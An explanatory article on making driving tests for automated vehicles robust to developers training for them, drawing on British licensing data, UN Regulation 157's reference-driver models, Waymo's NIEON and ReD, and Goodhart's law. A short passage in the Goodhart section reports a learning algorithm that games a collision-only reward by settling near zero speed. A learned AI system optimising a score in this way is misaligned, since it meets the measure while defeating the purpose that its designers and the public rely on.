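# Designing driving tests for automated vehicles that stay valid when developers train for them

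## What a driving test infers, and when that inference holds

A driving test is a short drive under observation, after which an examiner decides whether the driver may drive unsupervised. In Great Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the practical test for a car licence, which involves around 40 minutes of driving. The official guide, *What happens during the test*, lists an eyesight check (reading a number plate at 20 metres), two questions about vehicle safety, driving in varied traffic but not on motorways, one reversing or parking exercise, and a stretch in which the candidate follows a sat nav or traffic signs without step-by-step help. One in seven candidates must also make an emergency stop, down from one in three before the changes in DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025). Candidates fail if they make one serious or dangerous fault, or 16 lesser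 ones. Those who pass may drive on motorways, in snow, at night and in towns they have never visited, although the examiner has seen them do almost none of this.

Developers, regulators and researchers now want tests that do the same job for automated vehicles. This is harder for two reasons. Tests for human drivers don't examine abilities that nearly everyone has, but an automated vehicle may lack them. A developer can also prepare a system for a test far more thoroughly than any learner can prepare.

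### What the human test leaves out

*Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, goes through the parts of an American driving test and describes the abilities they leave unexamined. The written test covers the rules of the road, but a driver also has to cope when rules conflict or don't cover the situation. For example, going round a broken-down truck on a two-lane road means crossing a double yellow line, and most people do so once the way is clear. The vision test checks that a person's eyes are sharp enough, on the assumption that the person can tell what an object is and what it might do next. The road test covers parking and signalling, but not a burst tyre, failed brakes or another car running a red light.

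Koopman's main point is that proof of age is part of the driving test, though few people think of it that way. Being a 16-year-old human is treated as evidence that a candidate can reason about consequences, grow more cautious when a situation becomes unpredictable, and respond sensibly when something wholly unexpected happens. The examiner checks basic skills and relies on the candidate being a reasonably mature person for the rest. One could add that human drivers can be hurt in a crash, so they have a reason to be careful that the examiner doesn't need to check.

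An automated system can complete the same drive without any of this. Software that keeps its lane and obeys lights and signs on ordinary streets may drive for 40 minutes without error whether or not it would slow down for an object it could not classify, and the examiner would see the same driving either way. Examiners can fill this gap for a human candidate with background knowledge about people, but they have no such knowledge about machines. Koopman wrote that machine learning was notoriously bad at detecting when it faced a situation it could not handle. Newer systems may well do better, but a road test would not show which of them do. Koopman therefore treats a fail as a real problem and a pass as a bare minimum, to be combined with evidence that the developer engineered the system properly.

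Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, is keener on the idea. Krisher (2024) reported in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* that Liu wants a national test in the United States that would include an unprotected left turn, a stop sign and a small pedestrian crossing the road. Liu accepts that no test could prevent every crash. The aim is to keep poor systems off the road, which is compatible with Koopman's argument that a pass should not be read as proof of safety.

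Even for people, the driving test predicts later driving only weakly. *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025) reports that men in Britain pass the practical test more often than women, by around five percentage points, yet have a higher risk of injury collisions when they start driving. A study for the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) compared US teenagers' road exams with phone-app recordings of their later driving and found only a limited association. A designer who copied the human format exactly would get a weak predictor without the human background that makes it tolerable.

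### Terms for automated vehicles

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Driver assistance brakes, steers or warns while a human remains responsible for driving. A test of an ADS therefore has to show that the system can supply the judgement Koopman describes, which is still the human's job with driver assistance.

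An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to drive, including roads, weather, speeds and traffic. For example, an ODD might cover the streets of one city, day and night, but not in snow. The ADS's situation space is the set of all driving situations it could meet within its ODD. This space is far too large to test in full.

Testers therefore work with scenarios. A scenario describes a stretch of driving in terms of the road, the other road users, what they do and the surrounding conditions. One example is a car cutting in from the next lane, which is among the 14 competencies in the Mcity test that *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes. Once every parameter has a single value (a speed of 50 km/h, a gap of 12 metres, a dry road), it is a concrete scenario, and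 a tester can run it. Coverage is how much of the situation space a set of tests represents, by a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because a set of tests could include every type of junction in a city, and so have full coverage by junction type, without a single drive in the rain.

### Three assumptions behind a pass

To get from a good test drive to a licence, an examiner relies on three assumptions:

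- The situations in the test represent the ones the driver will meet later.
- The driver did not prepare for those situations in particular.
- The driver will go on driving in the way the examiner saw.

The assumption about preparation fails when developers train a system to pass the test, and the assumption that the driver stays the same fails when they update its software.

It is doubtful that a driving test represents even a person's driving, because 40 minutes is a small sample. In *Driving Tests*, Baughan and Sexton (2001) had 366 British candidates take the test twice within a few days, without learning the first result before the second test. Only 64% got the same result both times, and 16% passed and then failed. With the same pass rates, about 52% would have got matching results by chance. Disagreement between examiners explains little of this inconsistency, since two examiners in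 the same car almost always reach the same verdict.

Most of the trouble comes from serious errors being rare. Suppose a candidate makes serious errors at random, at an average rate of λ per test, and one such error means a fail. The chance of passing is e^(−λ), and the chance that two tests give the same result is e^(−2λ) + (1 − e^(−λ))². At an average of one error per test, the candidate passes 37% of the time and the two results agree 53% of the time. Agreement rises to 83% for a driver who averages one serious error in ten tests, and to about 90% for a driver who averages three per test. A short test can separate very good candidates from very bad ones, but it gives little information about those in between and cannot separate two very good ones. A system that made a serious error in one drive out of a hundred and one that did so in one drive out of a thousand would both pass nearly every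 time.

Automated vehicles raise a further doubt about representation, because their skills may not carry over between situations as a person's do. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that a self-driving vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not, so experience elsewhere does not help (as reported in Degroat, 2015, *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*). This is too strong a claim about systems that learn from data, which do carry some skill from one setting to another. A tester still has to measure how much, and cannot assume that the pattern will look human. Most test methods rely on the assumption that a vehicle that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones, but *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that most of the eight open autopilots it covered did not behave consistently enough to justify this.

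An early official test of a self-driving car cast doubt on two of the assumptions. In May 2012, examiners from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles rode 22 km through Las Vegas in a Toyota Prius that Google had automated. Harris obtained the records for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*. Google had mapped the area beforehand, chosen the route and limited the road and weather conditions. Its engineers still had to take control twice, once when the car braked to a halt at construction work. The car avoided roundabouts, and the department's head reasoned that the department could not fail an applicant over something the applicant had said the vehicle could not yet do.

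That reasoning is sound if the licence keeps the system away from whatever the test leaves out. A system that never enters a roundabout does not need to pass a test on one. The mapping and the choice of route are harder to defend, because they let the applicant pick which streets in its domain were sampled and prepare for exactly those. The stakes were modest, since the resulting licence covered only testing.

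The assumption that the driver stays the same holds only loosely for people. New drivers gain experience, and they may also relax after the test. The National Academies study suggests that its weak association could partly reflect novices who avoid speeding and phone use while an examiner is watching. With an ADS, the developer can replace the driver overnight. Sivak and Schoettle proposed a provisional licence restricted to the conditions in the test, which might exclude night driving or snow, and a new test once updated hardware or software was ready for the other conditions. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. An update may well improve the driving, but the old result is not evidence that it did. A mistaken pass also has wider effects than it would for a single learner, because it can affect every vehicle that runs that version.

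### When learners rehearse the test

The assumption about preparation has long been a problem in human driving tests. Britain's test centres use set routes, which the Driving Standards Agency published online until 2010. Learners could practise these routes with an instructor until they knew them thoroughly. A candidate who has memorised which lane to use at a certain junction will move into it early and smoothly. The examiner cannot tell whether the candidate read the signs or remembered the lane, and only the ability to read signs helps on an unfamiliar road.

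The Driving Standards Agency's *Real driving experience for learners* (2010) announced that the agency would stop publishing test routes that October, so that candidates would show safe driving rather than their memory of a route. The policy has held since. When the test began to use sat navs, DVSA's *Driving test changes* (2017) confirmed that sat nav routes would also stay unpublished and that candidates should not learn set routes. DVSA's current guidance, *What a mock driving test should include*, tells learners that their instructors will design practice routes on similar types of road.

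Candidates still rehearse test routes that DVSA does not publish, because a fixed route that thousands of people drive is hard to keep secret. In a reply to the 2017 announcement, one reader predicted that instructors would leave their own sat navs running to record where examiners went. In 2025 another reader asked whether apps that offer test routes for private practice would be updated, and DVSA answered that it does not support the apps.

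The British theory test provides an estimate of how much rehearsal inflates a result, which none of the evidence above measures. The test has a multiple-choice part and a hazard perception part, in which candidates watch video clips and click when a danger starts to develop. The agency used to publish every multiple-choice question. It stopped in January 2012 to end learning by rote, according to the press release *Better testing for better drivers* (2012). But copies of the old questions were already circulating. The Department for Transport's *Driving test, theory test and instructor statistics, January to March 2013* reports that new, unpublished questions entered the test only in January 2013.

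The monthly pass rates, which the agency released in a *Freedom of Information response*, show that stopping publication had little visible effect until that second date, when the new questions arrived. From February to December 2012, with the question bank officially withdrawn, the multiple-choice pass rate stayed between about 67% and 71%. In January 2013 it fell to 57%, from 67% the month before, and it was still below 60% in June. The pass rate for hazard perception, where the questions had not changed, stayed at about 85% throughout. The new questions may have been somewhat harder, and fewer people took the test that winter, so the ten-point drop does not measure memorisation alone. The department did conclude that the changes appeared to have lowered pass rates. In machine learning terms, the new questions were a held-out test, meaning material kept out of preparation, and the drop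 was a generalisation gap, meaning the loss of performance between familiar cases and comparable unfamiliar ones.

Economists had seen a similar pattern in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, apparently worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control something. The standard reference is now a reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on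 limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern was writing about examination performance, as the research glossary entry FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* notes, which brings the idea close to driving tests. In this general form, the law is that a measure tends to become less accurate once people optimise for it. This is not inevitable, and a score can stop reflecting a skill in several different ways. Goodhart also saw that authorities that have set a target like to show that it is being met, and may go easy on those who manipulate it. An agency that has staked its reputation on a new vehicle test could face the same temptation.

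A test can still be useful when people prepare for it. Baughan and Sexton argue that the main function of the British test is to make learners practise, since the law requires no minimum number of lessons and most people who fail train more and try again. On this view, the test can do good even if it sorts candidates badly. DVSA relies on the same effect when it adds faster roads to the test, hoping that learners will practise on them. This works as long as the easiest way to pass is to learn to drive. That condition is much harder to meet for an ADS, because its developers, or a learning algorithm, can train it specifically to raise its score, repeating a known scenario in simulation as often as needed.

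### Licensing, rating and benchmarking

The pressure on a test depends on what people use it for. In licensing, an authority decides whether a vehicle may drive on public roads. The result is a pass or a fail, a wrong pass endangers the public, and the applicant gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. According to Krisher, Liu pointed out in 2024 that Europe and China already put automated vehicles through basic third-party tests, while the United States let companies certify themselves.

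Consumer ratings, such as Euro NCAP's stars for new cars in Europe, compare products that are already legal to sell. Carmakers compete for the top score, and the organisers publish their test procedures in advance so that carmakers will design for them. If a rating overstates a car's safety, buyers get less safety than they paid for.

A research benchmark is a shared set of scenarios or recordings with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare methods. Benchmark scores don't decide which vehicles are allowed on the road, so a benchmark can be cheap, public and open to unlimited attempts. Those features also make it the easiest kind of test to train for. A good score is evidence that one method beat another on that material, but a licensing authority needs to know much more. An authority given such a score as evidence has to find out how often the developer ran the benchmark before reporting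 a result, and whether the system was trained on the same scenarios.

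## Writing down what counts as competent driving

A human examiner can decide on the spot whether a manoeuvre was sensible, but a test for an ADS may run thousands of times, mostly in simulation, so its designer needs a written rule that turns the record of a drive into a pass or a fail. Developers will aim for whatever passes under that rule, so mistakes in it matter more than an examiner's occasional lapse.

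The driving-technology company Mobileye explains the difficulty by separating perception from driving policy. Perception means working out what is around the car, and it has right answers, such as whether there is a vehicle ahead, that people will agree on. Driving policy means deciding what to do next. People may disagree about whether a car should have given way at a junction, and they often judge after a crash, when they already know what happened. Designers have to settle such disagreements in advance when they write a pass criterion for driving policy. They can require no collisions, obedience to traffic rules, a minimum safety margin, or driving at least as good as a reference driver's, but each of these criteria gives the wrong result for some drives.

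### Collisions, rules and margins

A vehicle that barely moves will almost never crash. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where the "safest" car would creep along in case a child on an electric bike shot out, and would block the traffic behind it. People accept some risk in order to get anywhere, and a count of collisions doesn't measure that trade-off. Some research benchmarks do include it, such as the CARLA simulator's driving score, which also rewards progress along the route. A ban on collisions would also fail a car that is rear-ended while waiting at a red light.

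*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has a narrower requirement. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are ADSs for motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, and forbids them from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The car at the red light meets this requirement, but someone still has to define "preventable".

Traffic rules already exist, which is an advantage, but Koopman's broken-down truck shows a problem with them. A car can wait behind the truck indefinitely without breaking a rule, but it has to break one to cross the solid line and pass. Regulation 157 makes an exception to its own lane-keeping rule for a similar case. A system may move partly into the next lane to get round an obstacle that partly blocks its own, if it cannot make a normal lane change and the manoeuvre does not increase the risk. The exception is sensible, but it requires the tester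 to judge the risk, which a plain rule would not. The system must also still obey national traffic law, which may forbid crossing the line. Rules can also be too lenient. Driving at the speed limit in thick fog is dangerous, and Mobileye points out that the law covers such cases only with vague phrases like "drive according to road conditions".

A safety margin measures how close a vehicle came to a collision. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. If a car closes at 10 m/s on another that is 20 metres ahead, the TTC is 2 seconds. But if both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, 5 metres apart, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, even though the driver behind could not stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. Regulation 157 therefore also sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres.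 This measure can wrongly count against a vehicle when another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, so the regulation lets the system restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking.

Mobileye's own proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a more elaborate safety margin. It uses worst-case assumptions about other road users to calculate safe distances, with parameters that regulators would set to balance safety against usefulness. Mobileye argues that a car which keeps to these distances, and responds properly when others break them, will never cause an accident through its driving policy. That guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. Setting the parameters still means deciding how much risk is reasonable, but RSS makes that decision explicit.

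### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

A reference driver is a model of a human driver that a tester can place in the same situation as the ADS. If the model avoids the crash, the ADS should avoid it too. This defines "preventable" and allows for situations in which no driver could have done better.

Regulation 157 describes two such models in an annex, as guidance for telling preventable scenarios from unpreventable ones. Both are supposed to represent a "competent and careful" human driver. Both can brake but not steer, and they cover three scenarios: a car cuts in, the car ahead moves out of the lane, revealing a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

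Performance model 1 works with fixed thresholds, so "threshold model" is a convenient name for it. In a cut-in, it goes through these steps:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, since drivers normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
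4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Performance model 2, also called the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates collisions by checking whether the other car's sideways and forward motion would bring the two vehicles together. It starts to react as soon as it predicts a collision and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, it brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² while comfortable braking is enough and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is close.

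### Where "unavoidable" begins

The main text of the regulation has a separate formula for cut-ins, and a worked example shows how far the three standards differ. Suppose an ADS is driving at 100 km/h when a car doing 70 km/h moves into its lane. The closing speed v is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment, and the other car must hold its speed. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose a closing speed of v, and dividing that distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds works as an allowance for delay. Here the limit is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. If the gap is 9 metres, the system must avoid the crash.

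Whether the threshold model avoids the crash depends on how fast the other car moves sideways. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and the other car measures 1.8 metres across its tyres and moves sideways at a steady 1 m/s, it leaves the 0.375-metre zone 0.78 seconds before its tyre reaches the measuring point. The model takes 1.15 seconds to react, so it starts to brake 0.38 seconds after the tyre reaches that point, when the gap has shrunk by 3.1 metres. It needs another 7.0 metres to match the other car's speed. The smallest gap it can handle is therefore 10.1 metres. From 9 metres it hits the other car at about 15 km/h, so the crash was unavoidable by this standard.

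The fuzzy model reacts to the start of the sideways movement, so it begins to brake about 0.8 seconds earlier than the threshold model and avoids the same crash with comfortable braking. The same regulation therefore leads to opposite verdicts on the same cut-in. The disagreement grows when the other car swerves faster. At a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s, the threshold model needs a gap of 12.2 metres, while the formula still requires 8.7 metres.

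Real near-crashes show the same pattern. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, took 38 cut-ins from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each driver's braking from the reconstruction and, for each model, kept the car at constant speed until the model began to brake. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

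| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical (median) timing against the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The human drivers had avoided all of these crashes, partly because the sample included only near-crashes and excluded distracted drivers. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average than to especially careful, so a model of a careful driver should do at least as well. The threshold model's three crashes all happened in fast cut-ins, where waiting for a fixed sideways distance and then for a fixed reaction time takes too long.

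The fuzzy model's mistakes are less obvious. It sometimes braked more than 2 seconds before the human driver, and once for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. Such a model may slow down when another vehicle drifts harmlessly within its lane, and so happen to avoid a collision that a careful human could not have avoided when that vehicle suddenly swerves a moment later. An ADS that did not match the model would then fail the test unfairly. The threshold model's flaw is more dangerous for licensing, because an ADS can pass despite crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. A tester who uses either model should check it against near-crashes of the kind in the test, and should report which model and parameters were used.

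### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, built a stricter reference driver for its own testing. Waymo (2022) named it NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired and has eyes always on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such person exists, because every human driver looks away from the road at times.

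NIEON differs from the models in Regulation 157 in its response time and its ability to steer. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, its response time is measured from when the situation becomes surprising and varies with how the situation develops. This addresses the weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the threshold model. Waymo simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so NIEON has the benefit of hindsight. Waymo therefore does not require its system to beat NIEON in every variation of every scenario. It groups scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and requires the system to do at least as well as NIEON in each group.

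Waymo tested both NIEON and its own driving system on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. NIEON prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93% (The Robot Report). *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) later found that the system did better than NIEON on serious injury risk in every reconstructed event. These are strong results, but Waymo built both the system and the standard. Kusano and colleagues also note that some uses of NIEON need expert judgement. The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts, so a system could match NIEON in all of them and still create conflicts of its own.

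In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver). It relies on active inference, a theory in which people act to keep events close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver predicts what other road users may do, heavily penalizes collisions, and brakes or steers once the risk becomes significant. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the research, compared the model with 52 people who each faced three conflicts at a junction in a driving simulator. The comparison used only each person's first response. Response times and collision rates changed with repetition, which suggested that people had begun to expect the conflict. Practice can therefore distort the human standard as well as the score of the system being tested.

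Regulators could instead compare crash rates on real roads, without using a model. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Crash data like this is better evidence about outcomes than any simulation. But the human drivers include drunk and drowsy ones, which makes them an easier standard than NIEON. Crash rates also can't be measured until the cars are on the road, and a licensing test has to be done before then.

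### When good driving spoils the test

All of these criteria depend on the test producing the intended situation. Waymo found that existing track tests for driver assistance often failed to do this with its vehicle. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes tests taken from Euro NCAP and from drafts by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

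In one Euro NCAP test, a child-sized mannequin runs out from behind two parked cars. The mannequin needs a run-up to reach the right speed, so it starts to one side of the parked cars, where the Waymo vehicle's sensors could detect it. The vehicle tracked the mannequin and slowed down before it emerged, so the test never triggered the emergency braking it was meant to measure. The vehicle also slowed for the parked cars themselves and for a nearby junction on the track. Something similar happened with a cyclist, whom the sensors detected over, between and underneath the parked cars, and with a stationary car, which they detected over the top of the moving car that was hiding it.

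The team therefore changed the tests. In the test with the child, they parked two more vehicles, blocked the view underneath them, covered the track's signs, and deleted the junction from the digital map that the vehicle relied on. In the tests with the cyclist and the stationary car, they used taller vehicles to hide the target. They also shortened the gap in one cut-in test from 7.5 metres to 6 and then 3. Waymo's vehicle made no contact with anything in any run, with or without the changes.

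Schnelle and colleagues conclude that such tests are far from sufficient for an ADS. They warn that a pass on the unmodified tests could create false confidence, since the vehicle would have passed without ever making the manoeuvre in question. They recommend an approach like Waymo's own, with much more simulation. Waymo has an interest in these conclusions, but the problem with the tests is real whether or not its approach is the right solution.

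With a fixed script, every vehicle meets the same parked cars and the same child, but a vehicle that anticipates well avoids the emergency, so the tester learns nothing about its emergency braking. The tester can force the emergency by adapting the script, but then each vehicle gets a different test, and one that sees further and slows earlier gets a harder layout than one that notices nothing. When the applicant makes the changes, as Waymo did here, there is also a risk that they will favour its own vehicle. The paper itself warns that a special map for a test track could distort the result, even without any intent to cheat.

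Testers could reduce the problem by scoring anticipation and emergency response separately. On the fixed layout, slowing early would count as success, which fits Regulation 157's requirement that systems show anticipatory behaviour. The tester would also need runs on the same street with no child, because otherwise a vehicle that crawls past every parked car would score as well as one that has detected a particular danger. For the emergency response, the tester could vary the layout but have the child always appear at the same TTC and vehicle speed. Schnelle and colleagues suggest triggering the mannequin from the vehicle's own planning data, which would make the timing more repeatable but would also make the tester dependent on data from the developer.

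### How far people agree on good driving

There was little agreement on how to measure driving quality when Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella searched the literature on human driving for *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021). They extracted 126 metrics, from average speed to how often a driver reverses the direction of steering. Only 26 suited their simulator, which had a single automated car and no other traffic.

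They then asked 63 people to rate short videos of the car's driving on a five-point scale. Agreement between the raters was no better than "fair" on a standard statistical scale. Sixteen of the metrics correlated significantly with people's ratings on a gentle lakeside road, but only seven did on a steep, twisting one. A larger average steering angle went with worse ratings on the lakeside road but better ratings on the twisting one. The most consistent metric was distance from the centre of the lane, which is not surprising for a car trained to follow the centre. Each video had only about five raters, so the individual correlations are uncertain. Even so, a designer who picked a metric because it worked on one road could easily reward the wrong thing on another.

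Since then, people have come closer to agreeing on what kind of standard to use. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard, offers either a limit on how often hazardous behaviour may occur or a reference model such as a competent and careful human driver. Kusano and colleagues combine the two. Regulation 157 and newer UN and Chinese rules also use a human driver as their standard.

There is much less agreement on how that driver behaves. Regulation 157 offers two models that can contradict each other. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind ReD, describes existing models of how people avoid collisions as fragmented, with many covering only particular scenarios or only response times. The paper attempts a unified model, but four of its seven authors work at Waymo, so other developers and regulators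 will want to test it themselves. Waymo has released the research code under an academic licence, which should help. In the same announcement, Waymo (2026) said it was still working towards agreement on reference models with regulators and with SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineering.

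## How training for a test separates the score from the skill

Pass rates in the British theory test fell by about ten percentage points when candidates could no longer memorise the questions. The gap between score and skill can be much larger for an automated driving system, because its developers can fix its behaviour in exactly the situations tested and leave the rest of its driving unchanged.

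### Fifty classes out of a thousand

Suppose an ADS's situation space consists of 1,000 equally common classes of situation, such as a cyclist passing on the inside at a junction, and the system fails 10% of the time in each. A tester publishes a test that covers 50 of these classes. At first the test is accurate, because the system fails 10% of its test runs and 10% of the situations it meets on the road.

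The developers then fix those 50 classes completely and change nothing else. Test failure drops from 10% to 0, while road failure drops from 10% to 950/1,000 × 10% = 9.5%. The driving has improved and nobody has cheated, but the failure rate has fallen twenty times as much on the test as on the road.

Some driving situations are more common than others, and a tester can use this by testing the common ones. If the 50 tested classes made up 60% of all driving, fixing them would cut the failure rate on the road to 4%, but the system would still fail 10% of the time in the rarer situations.

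So far, each fix has helped only one class. Suppose instead that the classes fall into 50 groups of 20 similar classes, and fixing the tested classes in a group also removes some share of the failures in the rest of that group. How much the fixes reduce failures on the road then depends on the size of that share and on how the tester spread the 50 tested classes across the groups.

| Failures removed in similar classes | Test failure | Road failure if the test has one class from each group | Road failure if the test has five classes from each of ten groups |
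|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Half | 0 | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 8% |

Test failure is zero in every row, so the tester cannot work out from the score which row applies. A held-out test can help distinguish them. If the original test had one class from each group, a random sample of the other 950 classes would show 10% failure when fixes do not carry over and 5% when they remove half the failures. The sample has to be large enough to separate these rates. With a single run in each of 50 new classes, the tester would expect 5 failures in one case and 2.5 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

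Fixes can also introduce new faults. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern*, argue that repeatedly testing a vehicle and fixing whatever went wrong does not show that it is safe if many faults remain that each appear rarely. They add that the practice typically relies on the unrealistic assumption that fixes add no new faults. In the model, if the fixes raise the failure rate in the 950 untested classes only from 10% to 10.6%, the system gets a perfect test score but is slightly worse on the road than before the fixes.

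### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In this model, the score is misleading because the test leaves out most situations. Scores can also diverge from skill in other ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, several of which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. A score is partly skill and partly luck, so a tester who picks the highest scorers also selects for luck. Suppose the true pass rates of many versions of an ADS average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a test of 200 scenarios adds random error with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Only about a third of the variance in scores, 2² / (2² + 2.8²), reflects skill. A version that scores 88% has an expected true pass rate of 80 + 8/3, or about 82.7%. Running more scenarios shrinks this error,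 but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has some.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the usual link between score and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary drivers, fewer collisions usually mean better driving. *DriveMind* (2025) describes how a learning algorithm that is penalised for each collision, and gets no other feedback, settles on a speed close to zero. Scores that also reward progress avoid this, but they can still miss some risks. *DriveDPO* (2025) presents a planner trained on a composite of collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort, and acknowledges that this composite cannot capture every risk. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 publications in which algorithms learned to drive from a reward, and found several recurring problems in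 how researchers had designed the reward.

Causal failure comes from changing something that accompanies good driving but does not produce it. One example is Tesla's Safety Score, which the company used in 2021 to decide which owners could try its "Full Self-Driving" software. According to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the company bases the score on habits that predict collisions in its fleet data, such as hard braking, defined as slowing at more than 0.3 g. In version 2.2, if hard braking rises from zero to 1% of a driver's braking time, the predicted collision rate rises by 24%, and an otherwise perfect score falls from 100 to about 95.

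People who often brake hard are probably following too closely or looking away, which would explain why they crash more. But a Tesla owner who wants a better score can change the braking and keep those habits. One owner reported improving a score by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light, according to Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes*. The magazine Consumer Reports found that slowing from 25 mph to a stop could count as hard braking, according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. Tesla's formula now ignores hard braking at yellow lights that the car detects, but that exception would not cover braking for the cyclist. A developer could make the same mistake in good faith by limiting how hard its ADS may brake because hard braking is correlated with crashes.

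Adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from the tester's. For example, a developer that needs a licence by a certain date may move all its engineers onto the 50 published classes, knowing that the tester will take the score as evidence about the other 950. The Tesla owner also belongs in this category. The owner's method was causal, but the owner wanted to get past Tesla's filter, and Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal category for actions by whoever relies on the measure.

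El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the score further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often very large mismatches between score and goal occur, and that frequent ones make the strong form more likely. In the 1,000-class model, further work on the 50 fixed classes is merely wasted. A score that discourages hard braking is more dangerous, because the mismatch is small on most drives but very large when the car must brake hard for a cyclist.

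### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

Keeping the test scenarios secret stops developers from tuning their systems to them directly, but every score still reveals something about the scenarios. Developers who submit many versions and report the best score will get an inflated result, even if they don't try to exploit this information.

Suppose that a hidden test has 200 pass-or-fail scenarios, and that a developer submits 100 versions of a system, all of which truly pass 80% of the time. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of each version's score is

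√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore score about 2.5 × 2.8 = 7 points too high, at 87%. The developer appears to have cut failures from 20% to 13% without improving anything.

This inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 4 points for the best of 10 versions to about 9 points for the best of 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so halving it requires 800 scenarios instead of 200. Versions of the same system tend to fail the same scenarios, so the real inflation is smaller than this calculation suggests.

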